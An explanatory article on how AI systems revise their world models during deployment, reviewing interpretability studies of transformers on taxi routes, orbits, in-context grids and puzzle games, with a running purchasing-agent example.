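# Which AI architectures revise their world models during deployment, and what that means for goals and oversight

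## What it means for a system in use to revise its world model

A world model is what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has learned about how its surroundings work and uses to predict events or choose actions. A delivery robot's world model might include the layout of a building and the expectation that people in corridors step aside. Systems learn most of this during training, before deployment. Because training always leaves gaps and the surroundings keep changing, a system in use eventually meets something its world model gets wrong. Depending on how they were built, some systems can correct the error only until the conversation ends, while others can save the correction in a file or change internally in a way that lasts. The correction may add a single fact or change the categories the system uses to sort everything it meets.

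### Training, release and replacement

Many current AI products contain a language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Its context is the text and other input it can take into account at one time, including its own earlier output. An agent is a model that acts over many steps instead of answering once. It needs a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Deployment is the period when people use the system for real work.

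The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the usual cycle, in which a model does not learn while it is in use. Developers train CodeBot on code up to a cutoff date. They freeze the weights so that use cannot alter them, evaluate the frozen model for abilities and safety, and release it. Users work with this model for months while the developers gather feedback. Eventually the developers train CodeBot v2, evaluate it and release it in place of the old model.

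If CodeBot's weights are frozen after training in January, they contain nothing about a library that appears in March. CodeBot may still use the library correctly if a user pastes its manual into the context. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from material in the context while the weights stay the same. "Frozen" therefore describes only the weights, and the rest of the product can still change. In continual learning, a system keeps learning after release while trying to retain what it learned before. In the Initiative's contrasting version of CodeBot, the weights keep changing as users accept, reject or correct suggestions, so the model in month six is no longer the one that evaluators tested.

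### Disagreement over the term

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. AI researchers have since used the term "world model" for very different things. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from rewards, it means a learned model of how one situation leads to another, which the agent uses to imagine futures. In computer vision it often means a generator of video or three-dimensional scenes, and in work on language agents it can mean a simulation of a website in text. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces these usages and notes that one group scores a world model by how good its frames look and another by whether it helps an agent finish a task, so their results can't be compared.

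*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, attempts a common definition. It defines a world model as a compressed model, built with finite computing power, of how the physical world changes from one state to the next. The team would reserve the term for systems that keep an internal representation of the current state, model how that state changes, and generate testable predictions. In an older dispute over whether a world model is mainly for understanding the present situation or predicting the next one, the team puts understanding first, arguing that a system can generate plausible futures and still have the causes wrong.

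This definition is useful for robots but fits office software badly. An agent that buys parts deals with suppliers, contracts and customs forms, and the team extends its scheme to small organisations only speculatively. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses a far broader definition, which includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) is stricter on a different point. It counts a language model as containing a world model only if researchers can recover some property of the world from the model's internal activity and that activity contributes causally to the model's predictions.

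The causal requirement is worth keeping, but the restriction to internal activity is not, at least for a comparison of architectures, because an agent can also store what it has learned in a file or a program and consult it before acting. The opening wording therefore requires that the system use its world model but leaves open where that model is stored.

### A late shipment, a slow winter and a split category

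Suppose a company instructs a purchasing agent to keep delivery delays short. The agent sees order records and tracking messages, chooses suppliers and shipping methods, and measures delay as the days between the promised date and the arrival date.

When a tracking message shows that a shipment of valves is late, the agent records a new fact. After a year of orders, it finds that one supplier often delivers late from December to February, so it changes a rule and starts ordering earlier in those months. The meaning of "delay" stays the same in both revisions.

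The agent then has to deal with two suppliers whose delays have different causes. The valve supplier and a cable supplier both average six days late, but the valves lose five of those days in customs and one in transport, while the cables lose one in customs and five in transport. Express freight that halves the time lost in transport saves half a day on the valves and two and a half days on the cables. Filing customs papers early helps the valves but does little for the cables. The agent can't tell the two suppliers apart from total delay alone, so to choose well it has to start tracking customs delay and transport delay separately.

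These revisions change different parts of the standard mathematical model of acting under uncertainty, which Zhu uses as a common frame. An environment is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and a new state *s*′ follows with probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). Recording the late shipment revises the agent's estimate of *s*, while learning about the winter revises its estimate of *p*. Splitting "delay" changes the list of variables that make up *s*, so every rule that mentions the old variable has to be rechecked. That list, with the relations among its variables, is the system's ontology, meaning the things, properties and relations that a world model uses to describe the world.

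Philosophers of science had already drawn a similar distinction. Paul Thagard ranked changes in scientific ideas from mild to radical, and Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022) describe his ranking in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*. The mildest changes are adding an instance ("that blob in the distance is a whale") and adding a rule ("whales eat sardines"). More radical changes include adding a concept, collapsing a distinction, and moving a concept to another branch of the hierarchy, as Darwin did when he placed humans among the animals. Thagard claimed that ordinary theories of belief revision, which add and remove statements one at a time, can handle only instances and rules, because the other changes rearrange the structure that gives the statements their meaning. Bozdag and De Benedetto respond with a formal system that reproduces all but the most extreme of his changes. Their system revises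 the structure of concepts itself, which largely concedes his point that revising statements is not enough.

The purchasing agent's discovery belongs in the middle of the ranking. It adds two concepts, and if the agent also moves customs time from "supplier performance" to "border crossing", part of the hierarchy changes as well. Thagard calls such a split differentiation, which he defines as "making a distinction that produces two kinds of things" (quoted on the International Society for the Systems Sciences page *Conceptual Changes (Thagard)*). Children seem to go through something like it. The psychology paper *On differentiation* examined how 3- to 9-year-olds think about size, weight and density, and asked in what sense several later concepts can come from one undifferentiated concept.

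Evidence that a system has changed its categories has to come from new cases. On familiar ones, the agent could keep its single category and add exceptions, such as "express freight is no use for the valve supplier". A long enough list of these would produce the same orders as splitting the category, for suppliers the agent already deals with. For a supplier it has never used, the list would have no entry, but an agent that tracks customs and transport separately could estimate both from the route and the paperwork before placing an order.

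The AI pioneer John McCarthy (1983) raised the same matter in a letter to the psychologist Susan Carey about early experimenters who did not distinguish heat from temperature. He believed that all concepts outside mathematics are confused to some extent, so intelligent programs must be able to work with confused concepts and revise them when they discover the confusion. He was interested in how far one can get with such a concept and which symptoms reveal the confusion. With heat, the symptom appears when someone mixes unequal amounts of hot and cold water. A single quantity cannot explain the result, because heat grows with the amount of water and temperature does not. For the purchasing agent, the symptom is that express freight works for one six-day delay and fails for another.

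After a split, the agent also still has an instruction about "delay" that someone wrote before the agent distinguished two kinds of delay. This difficulty is part of the question of what happens to goals.

### Stating a distinction and acting on it

The agent might write in a report that customs time and transport time are different problems, but still choose freight by the total of the two.

Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, distinguishes the manifest concept, which people state, from the operative concept, which they practise. Her example is lateness at her son's school. Officially, any pupil who arrived after the 8:25 bell was tardy, but in his classroom nobody was tardy on Wednesdays until about nine, because the teacher handed in the attendance sheet late that day. Diaz-Leon (2012), in *Social Kinds, Conceptual Analysis, and the Operative Concept*, disputes part of Haslanger's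 theory but agrees that the two concepts can diverge, and holds that one finds the operative concept by examining how people classify actual and possible cases. In an AI system, an operative concept is an internal category or variable that has a causal effect on what the system says or does. One can look for it in the same way, by giving the agent invented orders that differ only in where the days were spent.

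With neural networks, researchers can also look inside, usually with a probe, a small separate model that learns to read some quantity off the network's internal activity. A successful probe proves that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a tiny network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three internal units. One computes *i* + *j*, another computes *i* + *j* + *k*, and the third holds *k*. The output copies the unit with the full sum and gives the other two a weight of zero. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read *i* + *j* = 5 perfectly from the first unit, but overwriting that 5 with 100 leaves the output at 9. The unit is an inert representation, meaning information that can be read out of a model's internal activity but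 that the model does not use for the task at hand.

Larger networks show the same gap between what probes can read and what the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, comparing probes with patching, in which researchers overwrite part of the network's internal activity and see whether the answer changes. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but patching those parts no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little. Researchers using only probes would have wrongly concluded that the models relied on the final-layer activity, and would have missed the middle-layer activity they did use.

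To address this, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. The test isn't foolproof because, as Hu and colleagues note, later parts of the network sometimes compensate for a disabled component, so a weak effect may understate how much the component normally matters. Deleting anything may also disrupt the network in general, so Matsutani and colleagues compare the effect of removing the relevant information with that of removing an unrelated portion of activity of the same size.

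Whether a representation is inert also depends on the task. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation deployable for a particular context if it plays a causal role in the response to that context, and inert for that context otherwise. The purchasing agent's distinction could be operative when it writes reports but inert when it places orders, which is the context that matters to a company concerned with deliveries.

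### Where a revision sits, and who can undo it

When a revision affects behaviour, its practical importance depends on where it is stored, what triggers it, how long it lasts, and who can read or undo it.

The distinction between customs and transport could be stored in the agent's context, in a notes file or program that the harness keeps, in the weights, or in a learned simulator that the agent uses for planning. The revision could be triggered by a person explaining the difference, a run of failed predictions, a scheduled training job, or an email from a supplier that wants its delays blamed on customs. The trigger matters because it determines who can change the system, which may include outsiders such as the supplier.

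How long a revision lasts depends largely on where it is stored. A revision held only in the context disappears with that text, while a note stays until someone or something edits it. A change to the weights lasts until further training alters it or an engineer restores a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights at one moment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from the store a model consults, but no one has a reliable method for removing one harmful pattern from the weights. Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes the pattern, but it also discards everything else the system has learned since.

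Chu and colleagues build part of this into their classification. They distinguish predictors, which forecast one step ahead, from simulators, which combine steps into usable longer forecasts, and "evolvers", which revise the model itself when evidence contradicts it. To count as an evolver, a system must trace its failures to causes using replayable evidence, store the fix so that it lasts, and test the update, with a way to roll it back. Temporary patches in the context do not qualify. This standard is sensible for engineering, but it mixes how deep a revision is with how long it lasts and how it is governed. An agent that split its concept of "delay" in two, placed better orders for the rest of the session and kept nothing afterward would not qualify, even though its concepts had changed during the session.

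### Five kinds of system

A language model with frozen weights relies on what it learned in training and the information in its context. An in-context learner, usually also frozen, infers the rules of an unfamiliar task or environment from examples and observations in its context. A continual-learning agent keeps learning after release and carries what it learns from one task to the next. A model-based reinforcement learning agent first learns a model that predicts its environment, then plans or practises inside that model. AI systems for science learn models of natural processes, and some also propose experiments to test those models. The weather model GraphCast does only the modelling, and forecasts by repeatedly stepping hundreds of atmospheric variables forward in time.

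These categories describe mechanisms, and a single product can combine several of them. Chu and colleagues similarly note that a deployed system may move between their levels as the task demands. A commercial purchasing agent could run on a frozen language model, infer a new supplier's habits from the week's messages, keep notes across months and query a learned simulator of freight times, while its vendor retrains the language model every quarter. One part of the agent can distinguish customs from transport while another doesn't, as when its notes separate the two but its simulator still returns a single number of days.

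## What a language model with frozen weights can revise in its context

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and pass that list through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. The numbers at a given layer are the model's representation of the token there. Freezing the weights fixes the rules for computing each layer's numbers from those of the layer below, but the numbers still depend on the whole context. For example, "valve" has a different representation in a plumbing manual than in a text about the heart.

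A frozen model enters deployment with the world model it learned in training, including any faults. Keyon Vafa of Harvard University and his co-authors measured the accuracy of such world models in two studies, training small transformers on worlds simple enough that the researchers knew what a correct world model would be.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used records of New York taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a string of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The training data did not include the map. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic),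 and another on random walks.

All of the models did very well by the usual measures. Their top choice for the next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a probe on the last layer could identify the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. The shortest-route model found the true shortest path 97% of the time between pairs of points it had never seen together.

Checking whether a model's next moves are legal is a weak test of whether it tracks the board, though. Consider a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop disks until the board is full. Because a column is off limits only once it fills up, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It can also take a long sequence of moves to tell two boards apart, so Vafa and colleagues compared whole continuations.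 If two routes end at the same intersection with the same destination ahead, the model should accept the same continuations after both (compression). If the routes end at different places, it should accept different continuations (distinction).

On compression, where the true map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10, the traffic model 0.05 and the random-walk model 0.50. The random-walk model scored nearly perfectly on distinction, while the other two scored poorly. When the researchers tried to draw a map from the random-walk model's routes, it had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could only exist as flyovers. Occasional random errors don't explain these faults, because routes from the true map with errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan.

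Detours made the models less reliable. The researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With a 1% chance of this at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The random-walk model did far better, but its share still fell to 51% when the chance of a detour was 75%.

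Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*, after examining the random-walk model's internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, they found a pattern of activity that identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. They then tested whether the model uses these patterns. With the taxi one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its real position with the pattern for a different intersection, also one move from the destination but in another direction. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the turn that would have been correct from the substituted intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it chose it 8% of the time when the replacement pattern was for a random intersection. The model also represented streets.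 When the researchers injected an intersection and a legal move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most in 77% of cases.

So this model has a map and uses it, but it sometimes represents its position on the map unreliably. Its patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap, because they mostly occupy 244 of the 1,600 available dimensions. Normally the signal for the current position is strong enough to outweigh the others. It weakens when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination, a combination that hardly ever occurred in training. Another intersection's pattern can then become the strongest, and the model takes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues boosted the correct position signal throughout each ride, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression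 score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

That last number is still far from 1, so the repair is partial. The defence also applies to only one of the three models. In the models trained on shortest routes and on simulated traffic, only 13% and 17% of intersections passed the same decoding test, although both models did encode the direction to the destination in a usable form. The original verdict looks right for those two models. Random wandering covers the city more thoroughly than efficient driving, and the training routes mattered more than any other factor Beckmann and colleagues compared.

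During a ride, the taxi model revises only its estimate of where the taxi is. It computes this estimate from its representations of several recent positions. Erasing those representations damages the estimate, but erasing the record of past moves does not. In the notation used for the purchasing agent, the context keeps updating the state *s*, and the weights hold the map, which is part of *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).

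### Orbits without a law of gravity

A street map is a list of places and connections. Physics offers a harder test, because many descriptions of a planet's path predict it equally well. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. On new systems its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. (*R*² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.)

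The researchers then asked whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation from the orbits. The law, *F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*², gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. They fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on a small set of examples with the force on the planet as the correct output. Someone who already thinks in terms of masses and distances needs few examples to learn to predict force, but the model predicted it poorly. To see what rule it was following, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for five random samples of solar systems, and got a different formula for each. One was cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which leaves out distance. The same search found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses,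 positions and velocities.

The same paper reports a similar result for the board game Othello. Models fine-tuned to output the board often got it wrong, but in ways that left the set of legal next moves correct. Vafa and colleagues treat this as a shortcut. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model also has similar patterns for intersections with the same exits, and they argue that this is useful because confusing two such intersections does no immediate harm. These views are compatible, since grouping places by their legal moves works well while the task stays the same but is a bad basis for a new task in which the places differ in some other way.

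Two later papers dispute what the orbit result means, and they disagree with each other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the result to the way the model received its coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting representation, so before training, bin 3,500 was no more closely related to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only partly. In the released model, the best linear readout recovered position from these representations with an *R*² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate position for the planet, the model can't work out its distance from the sun.

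Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as plain numbers, and added some noise during training to keep small errors from accumulating. What the model learned depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, a probe could read off the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe could read the force better than the ellipse, with an *R*² of about 0.999 for the force. The first model resembles Kepler's account of orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles Newton's account of the force behind them. Nothing in the training goal favoured the deeper Newtonian theory, and the Keplerian model predicted better because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise.

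In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) think the fine-tuning did the damage. They used a linear probe to read physical quantities from a trained model without fine-tuning it, and recovered the inverse-square pattern even for systems outside the training range. They report correlations above 0.90 for these readouts, while fine-tuning could lower them to about 0.05. In their replication, fine-tuning made the deeper layers discard quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. The 2025 formulas fit this explanation rather well, since three of the five contain a mass but no distance.

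The two accounts disagree about whether the knowledge never formed properly or formed and was then destroyed by the test. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Liu and colleagues examined the representations that enter the network, and later layers could have corrected a poor map. But a linear probe alone can't resolve the disagreement, since the model might not use the force that the probe detects. It is safer to conclude only that excellent predictions don't show which concepts the weights contain. This matters to a company that deploys a frozen model when the task changes, since the model may have learned an ellipse when the new task requires a force.

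### Familiar words on a hidden grid

The taxi model's context changed only the taxi's position on a fixed map. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a context can also supply the map. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B, a fully trained open language model from Meta.

The researchers placed 16 common words with no obvious connection, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. Then they took a random walk on the grid, stepping each time to the word directly above, below, left or right, and wrote down the words in the order visited. The model saw only this string of words, not the grid. To continue the string correctly, the model has to put its probability on the neighbours of the last word, and the ordinary meanings of the words don't help identify those neighbours.

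To see how the model's representations changed while its weights stayed fixed, the researchers averaged each word's representation over its appearances in the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With a short context, the plot reflected the words' usual meanings, but with a longer one the words formed the grid. In a version with a ring instead of a grid, "apple" and "orange" were still close together at layer 6, as expected of two fruits, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, because that was where they sat on the ring.

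A plot can flatter a result, so Park and colleagues also measured the fit between the representations and the hidden grid. They used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between words that are neighbours on the grid:

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

The sum runs over all pairs of words. *h*ᵢ is the averaged representation of word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 if they are not. The energy is low when neighbours have similar representations. It would also be low if all the representations merely shrank towards a single point, so Lepori and colleagues divide it by the same sum over every pair, neighbours or not:

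*E*ₙ = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / Σ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Suppose the hidden structure is three words in a line, A–B–C, and each word's representation is a single number. Before the model has seen much context, A is at 0, B at 4 and C at 1. The neighbouring pairs contribute 4² = 16 for A and B and 3² = 9 for B and C, so the plain energy is 25. The remaining pair, A and C, adds 1² = 1 to the total for all pairs, so the normalised energy is 25/26, or about 0.96. After reorganisation, A is at 0, B at 1 and C at 2. The neighbouring pairs contribute 1 + 1 = 2, and A and C add 4, so the normalised energy is 2/6, or about 0.33, the lowest possible value for this structure. Shrinking the original positions to 0, 0.4 and 0.1 would divide the plain energy by 100 but leave the normalised energy at 25/26.

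In Llama, the energy fell as the walk got longer. Accuracy stayed low until the walk passed a critical length, then climbed quickly. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the climb, which suggests that the structure must form before the model can use it to make good predictions. Park and colleagues also report preliminary experiments in which altering the representations along the plotted directions changed how often the model named a valid neighbour.

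Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, which differs from the curve Park and colleagues calculated for pure copying. A model that only copied would look back for the last time the current word, such as "apple", appeared and repeat whatever came next. This succeeds whenever the current word has already come up, and for *n* words and a context of length *l* the chance of that is roughly 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ˡ. On a ring of 50 words, copying would reach about 64% accuracy after 50 draws.

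Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They gave Google's Gemma-2-27B long walks on a 6-by-6 grid, followed by a short test walk. The model gave valid neighbours much higher scores than other words, and it made very little difference whether that exact test walk had appeared earlier in the context. They also measured how straight a path the representations followed from one token to the next, on the theory that a straighter path makes the next step easier to extrapolate. As the context grew, the path became straighter and the scores for valid neighbours rose with it (a correlation of 0.99, though over only five context lengths).

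When Hosseini and colleagues instead gave the model a list of questions and answers to imitate, changes in straightness no longer tracked whether it answered correctly. They infer that in-context learning is several processes, and that the form of the context determines which one the model uses. Results from walks on grids therefore can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of prompt.

### When the words already have an order

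The 16 words on the grid had no prior arrangement, but earlier research had found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days onto a new ring, so that days far apart in the week became neighbours, and prompted Llama with pairs of neighbours from that ring.

The old circle of days, running from Monday to Sunday, remained in the two directions of greatest variation. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth directions. The trained meaning thus stayed dominant in the internal geometry, and the meaning from the context was represented alongside it.

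Yet with enough context the model's predictions followed the new ring. The largest pattern inside the model did not determine its answers on this task, so an observer who looked only at the largest patterns would have wrongly concluded that the context had no effect. Similarly, the purchasing agent might work for a company that uses "delivered" to mean "cleared customs". A few weeks of order records in the context could teach the agent to act on that usage while the everyday sense of the word remained inside the model. The weekday experiment doesn't show what happens when the two senses conflict outside the order records.

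### A map that the model cannot use

A model builds the grid representation while continuing a walk, but to count as a world model, the representation should also help with other tasks. In February 2026, Lepori and colleagues tested whether such representations do so in open models from Google's Gemma 3 family, with 4 to 27 billion weights, and in OLMo-2-13b from the Allen Institute for AI. They found that the models made little use of the new representations.

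The simplest experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In one version, the walk began the model's own reply and the model continued it. In the other, the walk came in the user's message, followed by the few formatting tokens that mark the start of a reply, and the model had to name a valid next word in its answer. The grid was at least as clear in the model's internal activity in the second version, but the model performed far worse. A delay of a few tokens was enough to keep it from using the grid reliably.

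The harder experiment tested whether the models could make a new inference. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two rows below it, and then a new word for the model to apply the rule to. The walk never jumps two rows at once, so the model can't get the answer by copying from it. On 4-by-4 grids, the open models got about 40% right on both the two-row rule and an easier one-row rule. That is unimpressive for the one-row rule, because naming any neighbour seen in the walk would score about 30%.

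To test whether the models simply couldn't work out the rule, Lepori and colleagues told them which word sat at which coordinates. Some models then scored over 75% on the 4-by-4 grids, so they could learn the rule from a written map but struggled when they had to rely on the map in their own activity. The words also had lower energy in the walk than in the examples that followed it, so the grid had already begun to fade by the time the models needed it.

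The leading models of 2025, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, did somewhat better. Lepori and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 walks of 1,500 tokens. Some of these models did reasonably well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when the researchers described the grid outright, so the rule itself didn't cause their failures. When asked only to identify the structure behind a walk, the Gemini models usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but the grading was lenient and ignored where they placed the words.

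Whichever model it uses, a purchasing agent that needs to know how a supplier's depots connect will probably do better with a short table of the connections in its context than with six months of raw tracking messages from which it could in principle infer them. A person can also check the table.

### Demonstrations from other worlds

Matsutani and colleagues replied in September 2026 with a change to the prompt. Their task was close to that of Lepori and colleagues. The model reads a walk of 48 to 80 fruits over a hidden grid, sees several pairs that illustrate a move of two steps to the right, and has to make the same move from a new fruit. Before this task, they placed worked demonstrations, each with its own walk, example pairs and correct answer. Every demonstration put the fruits in different places, so the position of "lime" in one didn't help in the next. The model could reuse only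 the procedure of reading a walk and using its layout to answer.

Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations across nine models from seven families, even when the fruit networks in the demonstrations had a different shape from the one in the final question. Similar prompts also helped on web-browsing tasks, on Othello and on two sets of abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

The demonstrations changed where the map sat in the models' activity but did not make the map better. A probe could recover which fruits were neighbours about equally well with no demonstrations or with 32, and the normalised energy of the walk hardly changed. But a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, because the same layout lay along different directions. The models' representations of the fruits in the example pairs also came to reflect the grid more closely, and in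 the middle and later layers attention shifted from the pairs towards the walk. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that moving the map made it easier for later layers to read.

To test whether the models were really using it, they erased either the map or unrelated activity. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the 4-by-4 grid, the figures for the loss in log-probability of the right answer were:

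| | Erasing the map | Erasing unrelated activity |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.117 | 0.221 |
| 16 demonstrations | 0.106 | 0.052 |

Without demonstrations, erasing the map did less harm than erasing something irrelevant, as expected if the model wasn't using the map. With 16 demonstrations, erasing the map did twice as much harm as erasing something irrelevant. The comparison moved in the same direction in all 15 combinations of model and grid tested, significantly so in 12. In this example, however, the absolute harm from erasing the map barely changed, and most of the shift came from the model becoming less sensitive to unrelated damage. The shift is still evidence for the claim, because the comparison is meant to correct for general fragility, but these four numbers aren't enough to show that the models use the map more.

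A model can also improve at this task without learning the grid's layout. On a 4-by-4 grid, the six example pairs and the new fruit account for 13 of the 16 words, and the answer is always among the remaining three. A model that learns from the demonstrations never to repeat a word can therefore be right a third of the time by guessing. Matsutani and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the final walk, which destroys the information about the grid. The small Qwen models did nearly as well as before, so much of their gain came from elimination. The researchers acknowledge this, but also show that when the models picked one of the three remaining words, they were right more than a third of the time.

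The stronger models provide better evidence. With 32 demonstrations and no written reasoning allowed before answering, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right, and shuffling the walk clearly lowered its accuracy, which elimination can't explain. The failure Lepori and colleagues found in February was real for the models and prompts they tried, but by September a different prompt and newer models had overcome much of it. Whether a model can use a structure it has inferred from its context can depend on what else is in the context.

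This complicates testing a deployed model. An evaluator who uses a prompt without worked cases may find that the model can't act on a new distinction, even though the same model, with the same weights, can do so for a user whose conversation happens to include several worked cases.

### A context as a temporary change of weights

Park and colleagues suggested that the falling energy reflects a hidden optimisation process, as though the model were training itself on the context as it reads. This is still a hypothesis, but *Learning without training* (Dherin and colleagues, 2025) proved the narrower claim that, for one transformer block and one token, the context has exactly the same effect as a small change to the weights.

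A block consists of attention followed by a small network, and that network's first step is to multiply its input by a table of weights, *W*. Take the last token of a question. Let *a* be what attention produces for that token when the question stands alone, and *a*′ what it produces when the context comes first. With the context present, the small network starts from *Wa*′. Without it, the network starts from *Wa*. Now define a change to the weights:

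Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*) *a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Here *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row, and ‖*a*‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Remove the context, use the altered weights, and the first step gives

(*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa* + *W*(*a*′ − *a*) = *Wa*′,

because *a*ᵀ*a* is the same as ‖*a*‖² and cancels. This is exactly what the original weights produced with the context. Everything later in the block then comes out the same too.

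For example, suppose *W* doubles the first entry of its input and triples the second. The question alone gives *a* = (1, 0), and the question with the context gives *a*′ = (1, 1). The original weights turn these into (2, 0) and (2, 3). The formula adds one new weight, which feeds three times the first entry into the second output. With that weight, the question alone produces (2, 3), the same output the original weights produce with the context.

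Mathematicians call this a rank-one change. It depends on a single direction in the input and shifts the output along a single direction, however large the table is. It is a very small change compared with ordinary training, which can adjust every weight independently.

The result holds only if *a* is not zero. In most real transformers, attention's output also bypasses the small network through a side connection, so an exact match also requires adding *a*′ − *a* at the end of the block. A full model has many blocks, and each needs its own change. Most important, the change is specific to one token of one question. In the example, it would have no effect on a question for which attention gives (0, 1), even if the real context would have affected that question strongly. Computing Δ*W* once from a manual and saving it would therefore not give the model lasting knowledge of the manual.

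The proof also doesn't show whether the model learned anything useful from the context. The algebra works for any *a*′, so a page of gibberish corresponds to an exact weight change, just as a page of instructions does. The experiments with grids and fruits show when the change carries structure that the model can use.

The equation does remove the apparent contradiction between a frozen model and a model that learns in use. The same output can be correctly described as coming from fixed weights with a context or from altered weights without one. The practical differences are in storage. Δ*W* is never saved to a file, so the change disappears when the text is removed from the context. Until then, an operator can read every message that produced the change, but can't tell from them whether the purchasing agent has started to distinguish customs time from transport time.

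## World models kept in notes, memory files and programs

A harness can preserve what a frozen model has worked out in its context by saving a record and showing it to the model later. The record can be notes the model chose to write, its private reasoning before each action, or a summary of a history too long for the context. It can also be a file that stays on disk between sessions, which may contain a program that predicts what the environment will do next.

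The purchasing agent could keep its discovery about customs in any of these forms. The forms differ in how much of the discovery survives and whether anyone at the company can check it. Much of the evidence about these differences comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The same model can score about 60% or nearly 100% on it, depending on what the model's harness keeps.

### Games that come without rules

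In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a handful of actions, seven at most in the public games. It gets no explanation of what the shapes are, what the actions do or what counts as winning, and has to find out by acting, over a series of levels that become more complex. This makes the games a fairly direct test of whether a player can revise its world model in use, and its ontology in particular. For example, a player has to decide that some patch of coloured cells is a key before it can learn that the key must match a door.

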